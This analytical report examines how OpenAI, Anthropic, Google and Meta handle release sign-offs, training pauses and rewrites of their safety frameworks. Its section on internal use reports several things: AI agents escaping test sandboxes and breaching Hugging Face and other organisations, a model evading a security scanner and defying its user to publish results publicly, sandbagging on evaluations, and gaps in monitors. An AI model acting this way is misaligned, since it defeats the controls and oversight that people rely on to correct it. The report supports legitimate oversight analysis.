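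Amodei's account of the release pause meets all three tests. He said that Anthropic had pushed back some launches, so it must have planned them, and that it did so because of an adverse finding about its classifiers. No earlier statement by an AI company's chief executive meets the tests as clearly. But outsiders can confirm almost none of it, because Anthropic named neither the models nor their original release dates.

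The release dates also suggest that the pause was narrower than the headlines implied. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so either the pause began after that or it covers only models stronger than those two. A CNN report carried by Scripps News said the company had continued to update its best models in recent months. There is some sign that stronger models exist. Freedom Bunker reported that people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had said the week before that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale, but these sources were anonymous and the site is hostile to both companies.

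A long pause in releases would be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. After six months without a release, Anthropic would have only older models, which now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. A pause of a few weeks just after a new Fable would cost it very little. Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure.

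Amodei did not identify the model whose full internal deployment Anthropic had delayed. It may or may not be one of the models Anthropic was also keeping from the public. Anthropic was letting staff use the model in limited ways while testing continued, and it approves internal use and releases through separate processes.

### The training delay

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns its general abilities from a very large collection of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay held back no product in 2026, but it might affect a release in 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and that testing follows.

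Doing security and alignment work before pretraining starts makes technical sense, because the weights can be stolen from the first days of a run, and data that teaches a model bad habits is easier to remove beforehand than to correct for later. Anthropic said it had set up restricted computing systems for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and begun reviewing its training data, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more.

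Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay, so Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described it as proactive. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI quotes Amodei as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. His claim is believable only in the narrow sense that no single event set the date. Four of Anthropic's models had entered other people's systems over the summer, and those events had surely changed what the company thought prudent.

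He also called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluator METR had estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months a year earlier. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that Anthropic's smaller research projects were continuing and would recover part of the lost time.

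Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. Tech Trenches and Freedom Bunker both take this to be the same delay as the one in the 30 November essay. They are very probably right, although the prospectus mentions only theft and Amodei later added alignment. If so, Anthropic had decided on the delay at least 35 days before the essay, and first described it publicly as a business risk.

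In the passages that reporters quoted, Amodei wrote only that "we" had made these decisions. He said that the Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, so that officer was probably involved in the pretraining delay. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause training, and Amodei presented all these steps as voluntary.

### What critics replied

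An early objection, from an X user quoted by Freedom Bunker, was that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and renamed the failure "heroic moral restraint". No evidence supports this accusation, but part of it is hard to refute, because if Anthropic's new secure computing systems were not ready in November, the project could correctly be called both late and held. It was a hold only if Anthropic could have started in November on its old systems and refused to, and Amodei's account implies that it could have started then.

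Tech Trenches argued that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, because outsiders never saw the November date and will not see training start, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The blogger still believed the company had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is the best evidence for the delay, stronger than the essay because investors can sue over it, but it supports the fact of a delay more than the reason for it. Outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check both the delay and the reason.

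The same post pointed out that everything Anthropic needed to sell that autumn had arrived on schedule: Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. This is a strong point about the training delay, which did not reduce sales in 2026. It is weaker against the release pause, because a list of launches would not show that Anthropic had postponed one.

Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, on the day of the essay. The rise is not clear evidence that the market saw the delay as good publicity because, as Tech Trenches noted, the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy them.

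In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not pace the frontier alone and that any measure beyond embedded evaluators would have to be industry-wide (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The measures Anthropic took in November were small, but went somewhat further than he had concluded it would go. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he still called its standards "woefully inadequate" and said that other companies that copied them would not be safe either. He granted that Anthropic sometimes makes some sacrifice to do the right thing, but said that at other times it doesn't.

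Others thought Anthropic was asking the state to slow its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let established companies keep out new competitors. If he is right about the motive, announcing a voluntary delay is an easy way to make a compulsory one look reasonable, though the voluntary delay would still be real.

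### Google's limited launch and its missing model

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). This does not show that a safety reviewer limited the release, because the restriction may have had other purposes, as with Astra's staggered launch. Without a test result that Google tied to the restriction, Argon passes only the first of the three tests.

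Google also shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), but Google is not known to have given safety as its reason. It kept updating its cheaper Flash models and then launched Gemini 4, so the most likely explanation is that the newer generation made 3.5 Pro unnecessary.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay training and OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no public record of Google's internal councils postponing any of the four. Google had reasons for caution. Its models were among those that escaped their test environments over the summer, according to CyberScoop, and in September Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build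 better AI.

### Meta's Muse, and xAI

The evidence that Meta held back a model is a statement by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In mid-September, days after Amodei's first essay, he said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He mentioned the delay while arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he thinks the companies should police themselves without needing permission or a cartel.

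The Muse delay was therefore a useful example for Zuckerberg, because it suggested that a company can restrain itself without rules. His account should be treated with care, but a real safety finding is plausible. Meta's framework would have required a delay if the company had rated the model "high" risk, and its models had also escaped their test environments that summer. Zuckerberg's statement implies that a launch was planned and gives safety as the reason for the delay. It does not establish what the testers found, how long the model waited or whether it also needed more work for reasons unrelated to safety. Muse counts as delayed on the scale, based on Meta's word.

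xAI has no publicly known case of a model that it held back, restricted or cancelled after a safety review.

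## Do companies change their rules instead of holding a model back?

A sign-off can stop a release only if the finished model breaks a rule that is still in force. If a company loosens the rule beforehand, or interprets it more leniently, it can approve the model on schedule. No reviewer objects and no executive overrules anyone, so the public record shows neither a delay nor a bypass.

Suppose Northlight, the invented company that postponed its model N4, has a rule against releasing any model that completes more than 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. In January an early version of its next model, N5, completes 27 per cent. In February Northlight raises the limit to 50 per cent, explaining that the tasks turned out easier than real attacks. The finished N5 completes 41 per cent in April, and the advisory group approves it. Northlight truthfully reports in the system card that N5 is below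 the limit.

Northlight's explanation may be correct, in which case the old limit would have held back a harmless model. So a looser rule does not prove evasion. A looser rule is more suspicious if a model was close to the old limit when the company changed it, and if the company cited its competitors rather than the danger as the reason.

### What OpenAI rewrote in April 2025

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025 with a second version, which still seems to be in force.

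| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | OpenAI may do so if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or below | OpenAI may release a High-capability model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Testing safeguards | Repeat the capability tests on the protected model | Test each safeguard separately |
| Critical hacking ability | Exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
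| High ability to speed up AI research | No release until the risk falls to medium | Stronger security for the model |
| Persuasion | Four levels, like the other dangers | No levels |
| A model that does harm unprompted | Evidence of alignment at Critical | Safeguards from High, for hacking-capable models in large-scale internal use |
| Outside audits of test results | A firm promise | At OpenAI's discretion, where feasible |
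| Emergency drills | At least once a year | A low priority |

The 2023 rule in the first row already allowed OpenAI to release a High-capability model, because the limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI had to bring that rating down to medium, and it noted that restricting access to trusted users might be enough.

OpenAI changed more in how it judged safeguards. In 2023 it planned to run the same tests on the model with and without its protections. It later called this approach "flawed", with good reason. If a model completes 60 per cent of the hacking tasks unprotected and 5 per cent after training to refuse, the second score looks safe, but an attacker who gets round the refusals can still use the model's original abilities. Paying people to try to break each safeguard measures the danger better.

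The revision replaced a fixed standard with one that depends on judgement. OpenAI had defined "medium" in writing, whereas the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) nevertheless presented the new wording as a stronger requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

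There is only weak evidence that this change allowed a release the old rule would have blocked. The timing suited OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT agent three months later. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. But the old rule might not have stopped it, because a model trained to refuse would probably have scored badly on the repeated tests. OpenAI had also said openly in the framework that it was on the cusp of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

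OpenAI loosened its rules more clearly in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. After that, no persuasion score could block a launch, so a dispute like the one over GPT-4o's rating would no longer affect a release. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its criteria for tracking a danger, which include harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. But it introduced those criteria in the same revision that removed the category.

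The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasoning unpersuasive and pointed to the 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. It is hard to see how that could fall short of severe harm. OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to its new list of "research categories" for dangers it could not yet measure well, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks, but it left persuasion out altogether.

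OpenAI's 2025 change to its definition of Critical hacking ability made its rules stricter and may have affected the release of Astra. The 2023 definition was very hard to meet because a model that can break into *all* software is almost unimaginable. OpenAI's description of Astra in September 2026 closely matched the 2025 definition, but OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the older one. Astra might still have been rated Critical under the older definition for new kinds of attack, since that part barely changed. But the 2025 wording probably made it harder for OpenAI to avoid the rating that led to Astra's restrictions.

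### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

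The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This is true only if the two models are about equally useful to the attacker and the rival's model stays available. The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If OpenAI blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 80, OpenAI could drop to 90 and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through ten times as many harmful requests as before. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the risk has grown.

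Rivals can also affect a release in a less visible way. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI did not commit to announcing this or to keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. A competitor's careless launch could therefore make approval easier without OpenAI invoking the clause, which it is not known to have done. OpenAI had already reasoned similarly about gpt-oss, although it rated that model below High.

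### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework.

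OpenAI had committed to three kinds of protection for a model with High hacking ability: security controls, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people or sabotages safety work on its own initiative. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. The accusation mattered legally because California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and, as Fortune (2026) reported, prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

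OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had explained this in the system card it released with the model.

The text supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI used the words "in conjunction with" in its description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards, in the next column of the same table, has no such condition. In April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in the answer, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also treated cyber as the category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to escape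 its controls. But OpenAI had listed long-range autonomy among the abilities it could not yet measure rigorously, so under its reading the safeguards would depend on a finding it had no settled way to make.

The timing is also awkward, since OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model that the stricter reading would have applied to. But the disputed safeguards were a condition for large-scale use inside OpenAI, not for selling the model, so even if the Midas Project is right, following the rule might not have delayed the public launch.

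### Who decides that a model is Critical?

A similar argument arose over the top threshold, Critical. If a model reaches it, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project agreed, based on what he called a plain reading.

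OpenAI didn't rate that model Critical. In September it gave its first Critical rating to Astra, which had no part in the break-in. The critics' case depends on whether Hugging Face's systems were "hardened" and whether the attack was "novel", two terms in the definition that OpenAI has never quantified. A successful attack on a real company is still strong evidence of ability, stronger than a benchmark score. If the critics are right, OpenAI should have rated the model Critical and stopped developing it in July. OpenAI did pause some training that month, but in response to the incident.

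In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra arrived before the update. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it had written the framework well before models neared such levels, and by 18 August it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said that day that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. On 1 September it set out what a Critical model requires, in the same post that declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

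A company that writes a standard while holding back a finished model has an obvious reason to write one that the model can meet. OpenAI's standard was demanding, but outsiders had no standard published in advance to compare Astra with.

### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's RSP, first published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each defining the protections a model needs once it reaches a certain capability. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights.

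On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to that standard. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees working for a foreign intelligence service. According to Anthropic's log of changes, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered, for example, an expert engineer who stole the weights to sell them to a competitor, with no government involved.

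Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. The change therefore meets two of the criteria for suspicion, because it made the standard easier to meet and came just before a model needed it. Anthropic called it a minor revision. There are good reasons for the change, since few companies in any industry can fully protect themselves against skilled staff who already have access. But Anthropic could have given such reasons a year earlier, or waited until after Opus 4 to make the change.

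Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have failed the older standard. If it would have, the amendment avoided a delay to Opus 4's launch. If not, Anthropic didn't need the amendment for Opus 4 and drew suspicion unnecessarily. Anthropic did at least publish the change, which allowed critics to object to it.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original RSP that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund described the new version as the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy specified the protections that would keep risk acceptable at each level. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes recommendations for the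 whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports that outsiders may review.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported, and it confirmed that it had also dropped its old commitment to delay releases. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can therefore decline to pause when a rival is close, much as OpenAI can set aside some of its safeguards when a rival is careless.

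A good-faith argument for changing the rules is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, it loses influence and the dangerous models arrive anyway. But Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, when it also had competitors and faced even less regulation, and it still made the pledge. Competition also does not make a model less dangerous. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

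Anthropic dropped the pledge in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it first had Mythos-class models. It still kept those models from the general public until June. Under the weaker policy, though, Anthropic may now end such a hold when it likes, and it presented its November delays as voluntary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, 134 days after version 3.0. The section headings remained much the same, so the changes were probably smaller, but readers have to match each release to a version to know which rules applied to Mythos in April or Fable in June.

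### How much does the wording bind a company?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined OpenAI's text using affordance analysis. An affordance is something that an object makes possible or likely for its user, as a handle makes it easy to pull a door. Applied to a policy, the method sorts each provision by how strongly it steers the company. A provision can demand an action, request it without requiring it, encourage it or merely allow it. The method then identifies who can do what under the policy, and under what conditions.

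The paper found that OpenAI's framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and requires none. OpenAI guaranteed the testers no resources, independence or time. The framework allows the chief executive to release dangerous models on his own authority, especially if other developers have done so, and only requests that the board's committee hold him to account. The paper described the framework as materially "nothing more than a PDF file" and concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation.

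The analysis is right on this point. OpenAI wrote flatly that it does not deploy High-capability models until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but an appendix gave its leadership responsibility for "accepting any residual risks", so the people who must obey the rule also decide when they have obeyed it.

Probably no voluntary policy could meet the study's strict standard, because a company can always amend a document it wrote itself. One of the study's examples is also out of date. OpenAI released o1 with a medium rating for persuasion under its 2023 rules, but the 2025 revision dropped both the medium label and the persuasion category. A company's conduct also can't be predicted from the wording of its policy. OpenAI's rules had the same loose wording in 2026, when it paused work on Astra.

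Since the analysis appeared in September 2025, California has gained the power to enforce a developer's published rules. But a clear rule is much easier to enforce than one the company itself calls ambiguous, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the law may encourage companies to write vague rules. The duty to follow current rules also doesn't prevent a company from changing them.

### The case for rewriting

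Both companies wrote their first rules before they had seen the dangers the rules described. In 2023, OpenAI called its estimates of the risk levels "speculative" and promised to refine them. Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 partly by what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. A company that kept every early threshold would sometimes block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the second problem, because its faults lay outside the dangers the framework tracked.

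Some revisions have also added work. In 2025 OpenAI extended its rules to cover models that deliberately underperform in tests, and told staff to assume the worst plausible score if they could not overcome the problem. Anthropic promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6.

This defence is convincing for OpenAI's new way of testing safeguards, because the company found and fixed a technical fault. It is unconvincing for Anthropic's pledge, because the stated reason was competition, and for the insider footnote, because nothing public suggests that Anthropic had learned anything new about insiders that May.

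At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the same process as models, so the executives who want a launch can also approve the rule that permits it. OpenAI could remove much of the suspicion that it changes rules to allow launches by applying a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change, but the framework doesn't require this.

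## Do approvals cover models used only inside the company?

Sign-offs for public release don't cover models that only a company's own staff and systems use. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate checks on internal use, but introduced or tightened most of these checks in 2026, the year their models broke into other organisations' computers.

Staff often have a model for months before customers do. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic had Mythos-class models about four months before the public did. Before release, a company may test how dangerous the model is, let employees use it for programming and research, and keep training it with tools that let it run code. A release review can't prevent harm that the model does during those months. If the company doesn't plan to sell the model, there may be no release review.

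The tests also create a danger. When a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it was able to comply, so they often weaken its safeguards to measure what it can do. Release reviewers need those results, so the company runs the model in its least protected form before they can review it.

### Which models had approval when they broke out?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July break-in mainly to a research model called Internal Model 1, which came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June for models it did not plan to release. During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, agents running on the model escaped their isolated computers, compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and then entered Hugging Face, largely to look for answers to the tests. No release decision was due for this model, so the incident did not involve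 bypassing one.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship product that summer, also took part. Its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had approved the model for customer use with protections that the tests did not use. When OpenAI later recreated the test conditions, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but a difference that large suggests that approval of a model with protections is little evidence of how it behaves without them.

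OpenAI also had monitoring software that could have caught the agents. The software already covered many training runs and most of the coding agents staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI staff had an earlier chance to intervene. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team began responding to an outage the agents had caused, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were. They made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed. Restarting those tests was the nearest thing to a sign-off in the episode. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting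 one, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions on 30 July. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that the misconfigured tests went back to April. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 to customers, limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, and had not released the internal model. Any approval of the first two covered use by customers, not tests without the normal cyber safeguards.

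Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse also broke into outside companies during cyber tests in 2026, KTVU reported. Four companies made similar mistakes, so the cause is more likely to be how the industry runs its tests than carelessness at one company.

### Planned checks and responses to incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have since described several limits on internal use. They planned some of these in advance and imposed others after a model had misbehaved.

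| Company and date in 2026 | What it restricted | Planned check or response? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Staff access to a long-running model | Response to incidents during a limited trial | Limited access returned, with monitoring |
| OpenAI, July and August | Frontier models using tools in research systems, and some training | Response to the Hugging Face break-in | Work resumed job by job |
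| OpenAI, by 3 September | Internal use of Astra and similar models before they pass an alignment evaluation | Planned check | No publicly known failure |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of frontier models | Response to a model's escape | Work resumed after 11 days |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | Full internal use of one frontier model | Apparently a planned check | Limited use continued during testing |
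| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to develop later ones, for 14 days | Planned check | Too recent to judge |

### The long-running model that OpenAI suspended

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored the model's actions. The model soon behaved in ways that the evaluations had not revealed. In one case, its user told it to post results only to the company's internal chat, but the task's instructions said to publish them on a public website. Its restricted environment blocked this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this model spent an hour finding a way out and published the results.

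In another case, the model disguised its actions after a security scanner blocked it, and wrote openly that it meant to get around the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. The low rating may be right, but OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards.

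The suspension passes all three tests for crediting a safety check with a change of plan. OpenAI had put the model into use, found specific faults, and withdrew it because of them. The usual commercial explanations hardly apply, since the model had no launch date or paying customers. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress.

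thezvi welcomed the decision but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. He also warned that a company that keeps patching individual faults without finding the underlying problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI's training on long sessions addresses a general cause, which partly answers him. The tests that it built from past incidents are more open to his criticism, because the next model may fail in a new way.

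OpenAI published this account on the day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had already learned to watch long sessions when employees used a model, and had restored access on that basis several weeks earlier, but it had not applied that lesson to its cyber tests.

### Passing a test before staff can use a model

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

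These measures apply only once a model is running. By Astra's launch, OpenAI had added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Blocking" means staff can't use the model until it passes, so this is a full sign-off. But OpenAI has not published the pass mark, and no model is publicly known to have failed.

OpenAI did report one test close to everyday internal work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a comparison with an older model does not show how much misbehaviour is acceptable. A model that underperformed on purpose, as Astra could when testers told it to, might also pass an evaluation it should fail. OpenAI had concluded from the suspended model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so it combines the evaluation with monitoring.

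### Eleven days in September

On 20 September OpenAI paused training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed both training and "internal inference" (running the models within the company) on 1 October.

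Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and tightened network access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than saying no route existed.

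The restart therefore followed a test that found faults, which is better evidence of a working check than a pause of fixed length would be. But OpenAI set the test, repaired the faults and decided the repairs were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

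OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days after the September pause began. That isn't necessarily inconsistent. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A company can therefore have good reason to release a finished model to customers while it stops work on an unfinished one.

### Anthropic's limits, and a proposal to go further

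Anthropic limited staff use of one unnamed model, seemingly because a planned check found the monitoring and controls inadequate. Amodei did not say what the tests had shown.

The 14-day wait is easier to classify because Anthropic wrote it as a rule for future models. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at developing its successors, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The aim is to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. CyberScoop described the wait as an experiment. It is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for an initial legal requirement.

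In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed combining the waiting period with a public release, so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. He argued that a company that doesn't trust the public with a model has even less reason to let that model help develop a more powerful one. He also expected companies to stop releasing their best models, because the work a launch requires on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions could go into the next model instead. If he is right, release sign-offs will cover less and less of what the leading companies build.

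Patel's first argument is only partly convincing. A model that strangers could trick into helping with a weapon may be safe enough for vetted employees who have no wish to build one. His argument is stronger for a model that breaks rules without anyone asking, as in July, because that danger doesn't depend on a malicious user. His rule could also weaken the release review. A delay would hold up the company's research as well as its sales, so executives would have another reason to overrule reviewers who asked for one.

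### What frameworks and laws require

Two rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern internal use. One, which is disputed, covers large-scale use of models with High hacking ability. Under the other, OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical. Neither clearly applied to Internal Model 1, because OpenAI did not rate it Critical and a cyber test is not obviously large-scale use. OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal deployment, but that would have come too late, because Internal Model 1 did its damage during research.

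Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a sign-off before more powerful training runs, but the company's November limits on internal use were voluntary.

Before the 2026 incidents, companies differed in when they completed outside safety tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed developers about this timing (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). One company said it had completed all outside tests for cyber offence, scheming and awareness of being tested before broad internal deployment. Another said its outside tests had finished only afterwards.

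California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their published frameworks, requires them to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the company still decides whether to use the model. Amodei has proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved to match.

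## How much of the record can outsiders check?

The public does not see the risk summaries that AI companies send to California. The public record on sign-offs comes from staff, court cases, leaked documents, company announcements and a few outside evaluators. Each source tends to reveal some cases but not others.

### Bypasses take years to surface

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
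|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test in India without the DSB's approval | Late 2022 | June 2024 | A former OpenAI employee |
| Altman's claim that GPT-4 Turbo needed no DSB review | Autumn 2023 | 2025, then under oath in May 2026 | Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* |
| GPT-4o's hurried tests | May 2024 | July 2024 | Anonymous staff |
| Postponement of gpt-oss | 11 July 2025 | The same day | OpenAI's chief executive |
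| Astra's possible Critical rating | 6 August 2026 | The next day | OpenAI |

OpenAI announced its own holds within a day, while the test in India stayed out of the news for about 18 months. If an 18-month delay is typical for bypasses, one from the summer of 2026 would not become public until early 2028. The public record runs from bypasses in 2022 to holds in 2026, and some of that apparent progress may be because recent bypasses have not been reported yet.

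Companies do not announce every hold. The Wall Street Journal first reported the GPT-6.1 Astra case, and the public learned of the Safety and Security Committee's two formal requests for delay only because Zico Kolter had to testify.

### The bias of each source

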